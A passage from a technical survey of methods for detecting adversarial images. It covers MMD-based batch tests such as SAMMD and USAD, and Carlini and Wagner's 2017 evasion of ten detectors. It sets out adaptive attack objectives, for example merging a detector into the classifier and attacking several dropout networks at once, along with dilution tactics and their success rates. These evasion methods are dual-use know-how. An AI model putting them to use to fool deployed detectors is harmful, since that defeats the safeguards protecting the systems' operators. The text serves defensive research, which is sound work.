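|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| JSMA | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Linear classifier | 10 | 10 | no usable attack |
| Decision tree | more than 500 | 50 | 50 |

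Fifty examples were usually enough. The exceptions on MNIST were the attacks that change the fewest pixels. JSMA changed about 20 pixels per image and needed a batch of 100. The decision-tree attack changed about one pixel, and 500 images were too few to detect it. The MMD between its images and the training images was 0.100, compared with 0.105 for ordinary test images. (This estimate includes each point's similarity to itself, so it is positive even when the distributions match.)

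Some of the detected attacks were easy to catch. The FGSM attack on MNIST changed each pixel by up to 0.275, or about 70 of 255 steps, which is plainly visible. Every value in DREBIN is 0 or 1, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that FGSM and the linear-classifier attack are straightforward to detect there because they produce values in between.

Their measurements also show that the MMD can be large without an attack. Mirroring the MNIST images gave an MMD of 0.306 and blurring them gave 1.021, compared with 0.603 for the strong FGSM attack.

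Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with a fixed attack, the Carlini-Wagner method. The test failed to flag a set of 100 adversarial MNIST images. On CIFAR-10, it failed even with 10,000 images, the entire test set.

The size of the perturbations is one likely reason. A change of 0.275 in all 784 pixels of an MNIST image has an ℓ2 length of 7.7, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average length of 2.05 against an undefended MNIST network. On CIFAR-10 it needed 0.169, which is less than 1/255 per value if spread evenly. The attack also computes a separate perturbation for each image, and in the bell-curve example separate perturbations largely cancelled out in the average.

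Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without significant modification. The classifier mislabeled the attacked images far more often than it does clean ones, so the two groups differed in a way the test did not detect.

### Three repairs to the test

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 and traced it to three faults in how earlier researchers had used the MMD. Two reduced the test's power, and the third made its false alarm rate unreliable. They called the repaired test SAMMD, for semantic-aware MMD.

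**A kernel on features.** The 2017 test compared images pixel by pixel, and in pixel space an adversarial example is almost identical to the original. To change the label, however, the attack has to change the features that the network computes from those pixels. Gao and colleagues compared several layers of a network and found that the difference between clean and adversarial images was large in the last layer before the output, which also has few dimensions. Their kernel is

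k(x, y) = [(1 − w) · s(x, y) + w] · q(x, y),

where s is a Gaussian kernel on the features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and w is a number between 0 and 1. The features do most of the work. The terms with w and q ensure that the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, which features alone can't guarantee because different images may have the same features.

The choice of features affects the false alarm rate. Gao and colleagues also tried quantities used by single-image detectors, and the rate rose far above 5%.

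SAMMD chooses its kernel to increase the test's power, whereas the 2017 test didn't tune its kernel's bandwidth to detect adversarial examples. With n images in each set, the random error in the estimated MMD² is about σ/√n, where σ depends on the kernel and the data. The true value is therefore about √n × MMD²/σ standard errors from zero, and the power grows with this number. SAMMD maximizes MMD²/σ by adjusting only w and the bandwidths of the two Gaussian kernels, leaving the network unchanged.

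A kernel tuned on a set of images will pick up chance differences in that set. The test therefore splits both the reference and incoming images in two, tunes the kernel on one part of each, and computes the p-value on the other.

**The wild bootstrap.** A permutation test assumes that the images are independent. An attacker may break this assumption, for example by making four adversarial versions of the same photograph. Two sets of dependent images from the same source can differ by more than reshuffled sets would, so an ordinary test flags too many of them. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a measure of dependence was 1% to 14% higher for such sets than for clean images, which was enough to push the false alarm rate above 5%.

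Their remedy keeps the images in order and multiplies each one's contribution to the MMD by a random weight. Each weight depends partly on the one before:

Wₜ = e^(−1/l) · Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) · (new random noise),

where l controls how far along the sequence the dependence reaches. The weights average zero, so a real difference between the sets cancels out, but neighbouring images get similar weights, which preserves the dependence between them. Repeating this many times shows how much the statistic would vary by chance. It brought the false alarm rate back to about 5%.

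Gao and colleagues compared SAMMD with six established two-sample tests on six attacks. With batches of 500 images and a perturbation budget of 8/255, SAMMD had the most power on every attack. It still had the most power at budgets from 6/255 to 20/255, and when they mixed clean images into the batch.

Later tests on CIFAR-10 by Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, show its limits more clearly. With 50 images and a budget of 8/255, SAMMD had a power of at least 0.95 against all five attacks tested. At 4/255 its power was 0.83 against PGD but 0.48 against the Carlini-Wagner attack, and at 1/255 it was below 0.20 against every attack. It also lost power when the attacker used a different network from the one that supplied the features. Against AutoAttack at 4/255, its power was above 0.98 when both used the same network, but 0.39 when the attack came from a larger one.

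The 2017 test thus failed largely because of the kernel it used. A test that uses the classifier's own features can detect the difference with far fewer than 10,000 images, though it needs more images as the perturbation gets smaller.

### Related methods, for single images and for batches

Because waiting for a batch is inconvenient, some researchers have adapted these ideas to single images. Expected Perturbation Score, which Shuhai Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds random noise to an image many times. For each noisy copy, a diffusion model estimates the direction in which the image would become more probable. The detector averages these estimates and compares the result with those of clean images. Having many measurements of one image partly makes up for the missing batch. Zhou and colleagues consider the method vulnerable to adaptive attacks that also use diffusion models.

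*One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) describes a defence called DDAD, which uses an optimised MMD statistic but still needs batches. DDAD queues incoming images until there are enough to test together, and its performance becomes unstable when the batch is small. The paper argues that this limitation is acceptable because perfect detection of single inputs is possible only if clean and bad inputs never overlap, and adversarial examples do overlap with clean ones. A batch test can at least control its false alarm rate, which DDAD caps at 5%.

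Feng Liu, now at the University of Melbourne, co-authored the papers on SAMMD, Expected Perturbation Score, DDAD and USAD. Much of the evidence in favour of these tests therefore comes from one group of collaborators, who also designed most of the adaptive attacks against the tests.

### USAD: measuring spread and instability

USAD (uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection) is meant to make batch tests work with very few images. Zhou and colleagues argue that in small samples the MMD mainly detects a shift in the average position of the images, while attacks also have other effects. Adversarial examples may be more or less spread out than clean images in feature space. They also tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes, so a little random noise should disturb their features more than those of clean images. USAD has one statistic for each of these effects.

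**Variance discrepancy** compares how spread out the reference set and the batch are. The spread of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between two different members, measured with a Gaussian kernel on their features. The statistic is the squared difference between the two spreads.

The earlier example with four numbers illustrates how the variance discrepancy differs from the MMD. The sets {0, 1} and {2, 3} have a squared MMD of 0.77, but both have a spread of 0.39, so their variance discrepancy is zero. The sets {0, 3} and {1, 2} have the same average, and their estimated squared MMD is −0.12, which gives no sign of a difference. Their spreads are 0.99 and 0.39, so their variance discrepancy is 0.35. With enough data the MMD would also detect a difference in spread, but measuring the spread directly takes fewer points.

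**Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy** compares how the features react to noise. USAD makes 200 copies of each image, adds slight random noise to each copy (with a standard deviation of 1/255 of the pixel range) and computes each copy's features. It then calculates a covariance matrix for the image, which records how strongly each feature varies and which features vary together. USAD applies the MMD formula to these matrices instead of the images, using a kernel that measures how similar two matrices are.

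Zhou and colleagues used a simple two-dimensional classifier to check that the statistics measure different things. Spreading the incoming points further apart raised the variance discrepancy from 0.004 to 0.22 but left the covariance discrepancy at zero. Moving the points towards the class boundary raised the covariance discrepancy from zero to 1.64, while the variance discrepancy stayed near zero.

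To combine the two, USAD first needs to know how they behave when nothing is wrong. It repeatedly draws two clean sets, computes both statistics, and records how much each varies and how far they rise and fall together in a 2 × 2 matrix Σ. If t is the pair of statistics for a new batch, the combined score is

T = tᵀ Σ⁻¹ t.

A statistic gets less weight if it varies a lot on clean data or largely duplicates the other. A permutation test then turns T into a decision, so the usual limit on false alarms applies. This weighting helps only a little. At a budget of 1/255, the power was 0.80, compared with 0.75 when the two standardised statistics had equal weight.

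USAD is much more sensitive than earlier tests to a fixed attack. Zhou and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with PGD at a budget of 4/255 and tested batches of only adversarial examples. With 10 images, USAD had a power of 1.00, compared with 0.29 for SAMMD and 0.75 for the best of three tests that combine several kernels. The variance statistic alone also reached 1.00, and the covariance statistic reached 0.49.

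The variance statistic's perfect score depended partly on the network. On a larger network, WideResNet-28, its power against the same kind of attack was only 0.32, even with 50 images, compared with 0.94 for the covariance statistic and 0.96 for USAD. But adding more statistics doesn't always help. When Zhou and colleagues added the MMD as a third component, the power at 1/255 fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

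### Adaptive attacks on batch tests

An adaptive attacker has to fool the classifier with each image while keeping the statistics of the whole batch close to those of clean images. Gao and colleagues argued that SAMMD is hard to attack because it tunes its kernel on part of the incoming batch, so the attacker doesn't know the final kernel. They attacked a version with a fixed kernel. Only 61% of the resulting images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for an ordinary attack, and SAMMD still detected the batches.

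This is some evidence of robustness, but the attack was limited. The tuning procedure isn't secret, so an attacker who controls the batch could simulate it and optimise against the kernels it is likely to produce. In 2022, Yigitcan Kaya and colleagues published a method for generating adversarial examples designed to evade statistical detectors. Zhou and colleagues based their attacks against USAD partly on this method.

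Those attacks use PGD to increase the classifier's error while reducing the detection statistic. Each row of the table shows a separate attack targeting that row's statistic.

| Statistic | 10 images, fixed attack | 10 images, adaptive attack | 50 images, fixed attack | 50 images, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Covariance discrepancy | 0.49 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
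| USAD | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The variance statistic was perfect against the fixed attack, but it misses four out of five batches of 10 images when the attacker takes it into account. An attacker can evidently control how spread out the features are and still fool the classifier. Reducing the sensitivity to noise seems harder. USAD is more robust than either component, presumably because an attacker has to suppress both signals at once.

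The 0.82 may still be too favourable. The attack's objective sums the classification errors of all the images but subtracts the batch statistic only once, with no constant to balance the two, so it may have put little weight on evading the detector. Repeated-step attacks are also listed as using only five steps. Carlini and Wagner's warning that a poorly built adaptive attack makes a detector look strong applies here.

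An appendix to the same work reports a more thorough attack, which follows Carlini and Wagner's approach, takes 200 steps and also keeps the perturbation small. Against this attack, USAD detected 44.8% of batches of 50 adversarial images, and the covariance statistic alone detected 41.5%. PFD, a recent single-image detector, caught none of the images made to evade it.

The average perturbation in this attack had an ℓ2 length of 0.072, about a twelfth of the length of a change of 4/255 in every value. Part of the drop may come from this small size, because USAD is also weaker against small fixed attacks. With 50 images and a budget of 1/255, its power ranged from 0.22 to 0.81 depending on the attack. Zhou and colleagues don't report how well USAD detects the 200-step attack when the attacker ignores the detector, so the effect of the small size can't be separated from the effect of evading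 the detector. Both help an attacker, since changes well below the usual budgets often fool an ordinary network.

### Attacks hidden among clean images

An attacker can also evade a batch test by putting only a few adversarial examples in each batch, without changing the examples themselves. Zhou and colleagues mixed clean images into batches of 50, using a perturbation budget of 4/255 for the adversarial examples. USAD's power stayed at 1.00 with up to 40% of the batch clean, then fell to 0.90 at 60% and 0.35 at 80%. SAMMD's power had fallen to 0.20 at 60% and was no better than chance at 80%.

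The variance statistic alone did better than USAD here, with a power of 0.78 when 80% of the batch was clean. The covariance statistic had almost no power left at that point and mostly added noise to the combined score. The variance statistic detects diluted attacks best but is also the easiest for an adaptive attacker to suppress, so a defender faces a tradeoff. The published experiments test adaptive attacks and diluted batches separately, but an attacker could use both.

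Larger batches compensate for dilution only slowly. If a fraction η of the batch is adversarial, the difference between the batch and the reference set shrinks roughly in proportion to η. For n reference images and m incoming ones, the effective sample size is

N = nm/(n + m),

and reliable detection requires N × η² to exceed a threshold that depends on the attack and the acceptable error rates. Halving the adversarial share therefore requires about four times as large an effective sample. Enlarging the batch alone eventually stops helping, because N can never exceed n. With 100 reference images, going from 50 to 1,000 incoming images raises N only from 33 to 91. The defender needs a larger reference set too, which is usually easier to obtain.

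The measured power of USAD with 100 reference images, against PGD at a budget of 8/255, follows this pattern:

| Adversarial share of batch | Power with 50 images | Power with 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 2% | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The earlier stream of 100,000 inputs, in which 1 in 1,000 is an attack, divides into 2,000 batches of 50. If the attacks arrive at random, about 1,900 batches contain none, and nearly all the others contain exactly one, which is 2% of the batch. At that share, USAD's power is 0.05, the same as its false alarm rate, so it would raise about 95 false alarms and flag about 5 of the batches that contain an attack. If the same 100 attacks arrived one after another, they would fill two batches, and USAD would almost certainly flag both unless the attacker had adapted to it.

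### Harmless shifts

A two-sample test detects a difference in distribution, whatever its cause. The limit on false alarms holds only while clean incoming images follow the same distribution as the reference set. A new camera, a change in the weather or a user who uploads 50 pictures of the same cat can break that condition. USAD uses an ordinary permutation test rather than the wild bootstrap, so it has no specific protection against dependence between successive images.

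Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of one harmless shift using CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs of the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the variance statistic flagged 9.75% of clean CIFAR-10.1 batches and the covariance statistic flagged 7.77%. Both flagged every batch of adversarial examples made with PGD at 4/255.

A higher threshold reduced the problem. With the threshold set so that only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches triggered an alarm, both statistics still detected more than 99.5% of the adversarial batches. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing whether two distributions are close enough, rather than identical, and allowing for a known amount of harmless variation.

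A threshold can separate attacks from harmless shifts if the defender has examples of the harmless shift in advance and the attack causes a much larger one. CIFAR-10.1 is a mild test because its creators built it to resemble CIFAR-10. The adversarial batches were easy to separate from it because the attacker altered every image and ignored the detector. An attack that is weak, limited to a few images in the batch, or designed to evade the detector could easily produce a smaller shift than a new camera does, and then no threshold would separate the two.

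### Acting on an alarm

An alarm doesn't identify which images in the batch are adversarial. Grosse and colleagues recognised this in 2017 and gave their classifier an extra "adversarial" class to flag individual inputs. Zhou and colleagues show how to split USAD's score into a contribution from each image, so that an operator can inspect the most suspicious ones first. The limit on false alarms doesn't extend to this ranking, and Zhou and colleagues recommend running a single-image detector on the flagged batch. That detector would face the same adaptive attacker without the advantage of testing many images together.

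The response to an alarm therefore has to suit the whole batch. Zhou and colleagues propose slowing down the source of the queries, switching on more resource-intensive defences or sending the images to a person. All three depend on the system being able to wait. If it has to answer each query immediately, the first adversarial examples will have fooled it before the batch is full.

Batch tests are better suited to data that arrive in bulk. Gao and colleagues give the example of a company that buys labelled images from outside annotators, some of whom may work for a competitor and slip in adversarial examples. The company can test each annotator's images as a batch before training on them, and reject the batch without knowing which images are adversarial.

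The frames of a video also form a natural batch, because an attacker often has to alter many of them. Zhou and colleagues tested 40-frame clips from 65 attacked videos of two kinds of activity and detected 81.5% of them, with no false alarms. However, they compared each attacked clip with clean frames from the same kind of activity, and a deployed system wouldn't know in advance which activity a video shows.

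## Ten detectors defeated in 2017

A batch test can't tell an operator which image to reject, so most proposed detectors examine one image at a time. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject and found a way past every one. One of the ten was the MMD test already described. The other nine rely on four supposed marks of an adversarial example:

- a pattern that a second classifier can learn to recognise (three detectors)
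- unusual values in the directions in which clean images hardly vary (three)
- atypical features, or predictions that change when parts of the network are switched off (two)
- an error that disappears when the image is blurred (one)

Blurring and one method in the second group are meant to restore the correct label rather than flag the input as adversarial, but Carlini and Wagner tested them the same way.

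Carlini and Wagner tested every detector with their own ℓ2 attack, a strong one, and always aimed for a particular wrong label. The attack searches for the adversarial image closest to the original. Against undefended networks, the average distance is 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10, and a useful detector raises it. No code was available for seven of the ten detectors, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt those.

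### Adding the detector to the attack

In the objective of the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, ‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′), the exact form of the second term is

ℓ(x′) = max(largest other logit − logit of the target class, −κ),

so it stops falling once the target class leads its strongest rival by κ. With κ = 0, the network only just misclassifies the resulting image. A larger κ gives a more confident error but requires a larger change.

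An adaptive attacker adds a term for the detector:

‖x′ − x‖² + c·(ℓ(x′) + d(x′)).

Here d(x′) is the penalty for alerting the detector. The attacker uses gradient descent to look for changes that reduce the whole sum. Like the classifier, the detector is a function of the pixels, and the attacker can usually follow its gradient as easily as the classifier's.

If the detector is itself a neural network, the attacker can merge it with the classifier. Let Z(x) be the classifier's logits for N classes, and let D(x) be the detector's raw score, which is positive when it flags the image. Carlini and Wagner defined a combined classifier G with one extra class, "adversarial":

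- for each of the N original classes, G gives the same logit as Z
- for the extra class, G gives (D(x) + 1) × the largest logit in Z(x)

Suppose the largest logit is 8, for "cat". If D(x) = 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and G outputs "adversarial". If D(x) = −0.5, it scores 4 and G outputs "cat". A non-cat image that G labels "cat" has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector, and an unmodified existing attack can search for such an image.

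The formula for the extra class keeps its score on roughly the same scale as the logits. This matters because a single constant c has to balance the size of the perturbation against the other terms throughout the search, and no value of c works if those terms change in scale by a factor of thousands.

Probabilities cause this problem. With two classes, the probability of the wrong one is 1/(1 + eᵍ), where g is the correct logit's lead over the other. When g is 10, reducing the lead by a small amount δ raises the probability by about 0.000045δ. When g is 0, it raises the probability by 0.25δ, about 5,500 times as much. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large when the label is about to change. An attack on the logits avoids this because the lead falls by δ in both cases.

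This numerical problem can make a weak detector look strong. Several of the 2016 and 2017 papers tested attackers who knew of the detector, but their results were encouraging partly because those attacks were weak or badly set up.

### Detectors trained on adversarial examples

The most direct approach is to generate adversarial examples and train a network to recognise them. Grosse and colleagues attacked an ordinary classifier and used the resulting images to train a new one with an extra "adversarial" class. Gong, Wang and Ku, in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins* (2017), left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to distinguish clean images from attacked ones.

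On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues' network flagged more than 99.7% of FGSM examples with perturbations of 0.2 or more, and 84% of JSMA examples. It also wrongly flagged about 0.5% of clean images. The attacks targeted the defended network directly, with full access to it. However, a network trained only on FGSM examples flagged fewer than 10% of JSMA examples and misclassified the rest. Grosse and colleagues also conceded in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks defeat their method, though these attacks require more computation.

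Carlini and Wagner trained both detectors on examples from the stronger attack to give them a better chance. On MNIST, the two caught 98.5% and 98% of adversarial examples from a fixed attack. The adaptive attack succeeded every time, though it raised the average distance from 2.05 to 2.26 for Grosse and colleagues' detector and to 2.31 for Gong's, an increase of roughly 10%. On CIFAR-10, neither detector could catch 70% of examples from even the fixed attack without flagging 40% of clean images, and the adaptive attack evaded both with less than 5% extra distortion.

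An attacker didn't need access to the trained detector either. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training images in half, trained a defended network on each half, and used adversarial examples built against one network to fool the other. This worked 98% of the time at an average distance of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same experiment on undefended networks.

The detector in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) is a small network that branches off the classifier at an inner layer, so it receives the features computed there instead of raw pixels. On equal numbers of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, it was more than 80% accurate for every attack that cut the classifier's own accuracy below 30%.

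Carlini and Wagner confirmed that this detector catches 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against their own attack, which was also fixed, the best version they could train caught 81% of examples and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. In the earlier stream of 100,000 inputs with 100 attacks, that would mean about 28,000 false alarms for 81 attacks caught. The adaptive attack evaded the detector completely and raised the average distance by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227. The larger distance is still equivalent to changing each colour value by about 1 step in 255.

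Part of the poor result against the fixed attack may come from training, which Carlini and Wagner found difficult and very sensitive to its settings. Metzen and colleagues had the same difficulty on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A detector trained on one weak attack did no better than chance, yet a detector trained on a stronger version of the same attack recognised the weak one with 78% accuracy, so the first detector had failed to learn a signal that was present.

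Metzen and colleagues had also built their own adaptive attack. At each step, it changed every pixel value by a weighted mix of two directions, one that increased the classifier's error and one that made the detector less likely to flag the image. It used only the signs of the gradients, so a difference in size between the two gradients did not affect the mix. For some weights, the detector's accuracy fell almost to chance while the classifier's stayed below 30%.

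They then retrained the detector against this attack, generating new examples as the detector changed. Its accuracy stayed above 70% for every weight. Carlini and Wagner describe training the detector only in the ordinary way, so their result doesn't directly measure the retrained version. An accuracy of 70% would still be too low for most uses, since guessing gives 50%.

### Principal components and the borders of MNIST

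Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of images varies most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. For MNIST this yields 784 directions, or components, as many as there are pixels in an image. The early ones capture broad differences between digits, and clean images hardly vary along the last ones. If attacks move images along these last components, even a tiny shift is easy to detect, as the earlier bell-curve example showed.

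Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, proposed a detector that uses an image's coefficients, which are its positions along each principal component. The detector divides each coefficient by its standard deviation on the training images. Its score is the variance of the late coefficients, starting from the 700th on MNIST and the 2,500th of 3,072 on CIFAR-10. They reported an AUROC of 100% against FGSM on both datasets. Against an attack with many small steps, it was 100% on MNIST and 92.8% on CIFAR-10. Every FGSM image on MNIST scored more than 10 billion standard deviations above the clean average.

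Carlini and Wagner reproduced the MNIST result with their own attack and then looked for why the number was so large. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so the pixels around the border are almost always exactly 0. The last 74 components consist mostly of these border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. These 74 components make up most of the 85 coefficients in the detector's score.

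Dividing by a tiny standard deviation greatly magnifies small changes. If the standard deviation of a component is 10⁻¹⁵, a change of 0.01 along it becomes a coefficient of 10 trillion. The detector was in effect checking whether the border was perfectly black. Ordinary attacks fail this check because they aren't designed to avoid slight changes to border pixels.

CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and when Carlini and Wagner repeated the measurement on them, they found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. Hendrycks and Gimpel got their good result on CIFAR-10 against cruder attacks. Their FGSM attack changed every pixel value by 10/255, an ℓ2 distance of about 2.2, which is roughly 13 times the average for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

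Even on MNIST, an attacker can easily avoid the signal by leaving the border unchanged. Carlini and Wagner generated adversarial examples that differed from the originals only in the early components, so the late coefficients, and therefore the detector's score, stayed the same.

Hendrycks and Gimpel had attempted such an evasion and failed. They required the variance of the late coefficients to stay within one standard deviation of the clean average, and enforced this with a penalty that rises to infinity at the edges of the range. Under this constraint, their search produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed for 92% of CIFAR-10 images. It probably failed on MNIST because the penalty is a logarithm that is undefined outside the permitted range, and even a faint change to the border of a digit image pushes the variance far above that range. An attacker who leaves the late coefficients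 unchanged avoids this problem.

Another defence assumes that adversarial examples depend on late principal components, and removes those components. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) trains classifiers on only the first k components, so that changes to the others have no effect. The paper tests this against an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and the defence. For a small MNIST network with k = 40, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded within an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 on 29.5% of images, compared with about 65% without the defence. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than a percentage point.

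Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such networks, keeping between 9 and 784 components. The most robust one kept 25 and took nearly three times as much distortion to fool as the one that kept all 784. But these were fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives every number from the layer before, and such networks are easy to attack. Almost any standard convolutional network, the usual design for images, was more accurate and harder to fool, even without a defence.

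To separate the effect of the components from that of the network design, Carlini and Wagner projected each image onto its early components, turned the result back into an image and gave that to a convolutional network, which was no more robust than one given the original image. Bhagoji and colleagues had also found only a marginal gain with a convolutional network. Adversarial examples can therefore work without the late components, even if ordinary attacks use them.

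Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, applied PCA to the outputs of a network's inner layers. At first they used the last principal components of one layer, which separated clean from adversarial ImageNet photographs with more than 99% accuracy. They abandoned this method because those components contribute almost nothing to the classification, so an attacker who knew of the defence could erase the traces of the attack from them. Their final detector computes several statistics from each layer's outputs, including extremes and percentiles, and passes them through a series of simple classifiers, one per layer. An image leaves the series as soon as one classifier labels it normal, so the detector flags only images that every classifier labels adversarial.

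Li and Li chose statistics without useful gradients to block gradient attacks, but an attack not adapted to their detector was enough to defeat it. The detector's first stage caught 62% of adversarial MNIST images made with the Carlini-Wagner attack and wrongly flagged 37% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it caught 56% and wrongly flagged 40%.

Carlini and Wagner also give false positive rates of 92% and 98% for the whole series, assuming that a single suspicious stage is enough to reject an image. In Li and Li's design, one stage is instead enough to accept an image. Later stages therefore reduce false alarms but can't catch an attack that the first stage has accepted, so at these settings the detector would still miss at least 38% of attacks on MNIST and 44% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner didn't test it on ImageNet, the only dataset Li and Li had used, but argued that ImageNet classifiers are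 even easier to attack.

### Density in feature space

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from the assumption that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. They reasoned that an image pushed into the wrong class would rarely land among real members of that class. To measure this, they compared its features with those of the training images that carry the label the network has just predicted. If φ(x) stands for the features of image x in the last hidden layer, t for the predicted label and Xₜ for the training images with that label, the density score is

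K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) × Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖²/σ²),

where the sum runs over all images s in Xₜ and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The exponent is negative, so nearby training images count for more. (Carlini and Wagner's paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would make the most distant images score as the most typical.) For example, with three training images at distances of σ/2, σ and 2σ, the terms are 0.779, 0.368 and 0.018, and the score is 0.39. If all three were 3σ away, it would be about 0.0001. The detector flags an image whose score falls below a threshold.

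Feinman and colleagues also measured a second quantity, dropout uncertainty, which reflects how much the network's predictions vary when random parts of it are switched off. For each attack on CIFAR-10, they compared both quantities before and after the change:

| Attack | Average ℓ2 change | Density fell | Uncertainty rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.74 | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| Many small steps, stopping once the label changes | 0.48 | 76.4% | 83.4% |
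| Many small steps, continuing well beyond that point | 2.14 | 98.8% | 4.0% |
| JSMA | 3.45 | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, version that changes few pixels | 2.70 | 92.4% | 92.9% |

A detector that combined the two quantities had an AUROC of 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 92.6% on MNIST, averaged over these attacks.

Carlini and Wagner repeated the density measurement on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 version of their attack and got the opposite result. The adversarial image had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases. A detector that flags low density can't work here, even against an attack that wasn't adapted to evade it, because it would usually flag the original photograph before the altered one.

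The two sets of results are compatible because the attacks were so different. The version that changes few pixels moved images by an average of 2.70, about 16 times the 0.169 of the ℓ2 version on an undefended network. The classifiers also differed in accuracy on clean images, with 82.6% for Feinman and colleagues' network and 91.5% for Carlini and Wagner's standard one.

An altered copy can also have a higher density than the original, because the score compares the original with training images of its own class and the copy with training images of the wrong class. Feinman and colleagues had observed on MNIST that an image's density under the wrong class rises as an attack proceeds, but they expected it to stay below the levels typical of real members of that class. However, an unusual photograph of a dog may have a low density among dogs, and its altered copy can easily have a higher density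 among cats.

On MNIST the detector did catch the fixed attack, so Carlini and Wagner built an adaptive one. The penalty they added was

d(x′) = max(−log K(x′) − m, 0),

where m is the median of −log K over the training images. This penalty reaches zero only when the altered image looks more typical than half of the training images, so the attacker aims well inside the normal range instead of just under the detector's threshold.

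The attack first found an ordinary adversarial example and then adjusted it until the penalty disappeared. Using two phases allowed a different value of c in each. To save time, the attack estimated the density from 100 random training images instead of all of them.

The attack worked, but the average distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81. Spread evenly, a distance of 3.81 changes every pixel by about 35 of 255 steps, and Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that people begin to notice changes of this size. Density in feature space was therefore a real obstacle on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner compare the detector to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the training images closest to it, and note that similar methods had proved fairly robust on MNIST. Keeping the training data secret would not have helped much, because an attacker who had only 5% of the data, none of it used by the defender,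 succeeded at the same average distance.

### Dropout and the attack that almost failed

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Feinman and colleagues left it on after training, ran each image through the network 50 times and measured how much the outputs varied. If Fᵣ(x) is the list of class probabilities on one run, the uncertainty is

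U(x) = average of ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖average of Fᵣ(x)‖².

If two runs both give (1, 0), the uncertainty is 1 − 1 = 0. If one gives (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), and the uncertainty is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The idea is that a clean image keeps its label whichever units are missing, while an adversarial example's label depends on the precise state of the network.

This was the best of the ten detectors. Against the fixed Carlini-Wagner attack, it caught 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

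Carlini and Wagner first tried the same adaptive method as before. They built a combined classifier with an extra class whose score depended on U(x), and attacked that. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. A researcher who stopped there could have reported that the detector withstands most attacks by someone with full knowledge of it.

Carlini and Wagner instead asked why the search was failing. The uncertainty is calculated from probabilities, not logits, so its scale varies enormously during the search and no value of c suits all of it. They dropped U(x) from the objective altogether. The attacker needs the network to give the target label whichever units are missing, and can ask for that directly. They drew K random selections of units, which gave K ordinary networks with logits Z₁ to Z_K, and added up the usual attack term for each:

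ℓ′(x′) = ℓ(x′; Z₁) + ℓ(x′; Z₂) + … + ℓ(x′; Z_K).

An image that fools all K networks will probably fool other random selections too, in which case its uncertainty is low. This attack evaded the defence 98% of the time. Both experiments used the same detector, so the difference came entirely from the attacker's objective.

Feinman and colleagues' own measurements had already shown signs of this weakness. When an attack on CIFAR-10 continued well past the point where the label changed, uncertainty rose in only 4% of cases. An attacker could usually make the network's predictions more stable than on the original photograph just by continuing the attack.

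Evading this detector required larger changes to the images, though. The average distance rose to 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10, which Carlini and Wagner said was about five times the distance for an undefended network. The CIFAR-10 changes were still invisible to people. They called this detector the only one of the ten that was not completely broken. An image that fools many random versions of a network is close to being one that transfers between separately trained networks, so the detector made an attack with full knowledge almost as hard as one without it. In a transfer test on MNIST, raising the average distance from 3.68 to 4.23 was enough to fool a separately trained network 98% of the time.

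### Blurring

Li and Li also tried blurring images before classification by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. For ImageNet photographs that their detector had flagged, the correct label was almost never among the network's top five answers before blurring, but it was there 73% of the time afterward. The figure for the original photographs was 86.5%. They called the experiment "overly simplistic" and offered it mainly to show how fragile some perturbations are.

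The blur removed 80% of the errors caused by the fixed attack when the network only just misclassified the images. Carlini and Wagner found that high-confidence adversarial examples were still misclassified after blurring, but these required about three times the usual distortion. Averaging over 3 × 3 blocks is equivalent to a convolutional layer with fixed weights, so the blur and the classifier together form a slightly deeper network. An attacker who knows about the blur can attack that network directly, which took no more distortion than attacking the original.

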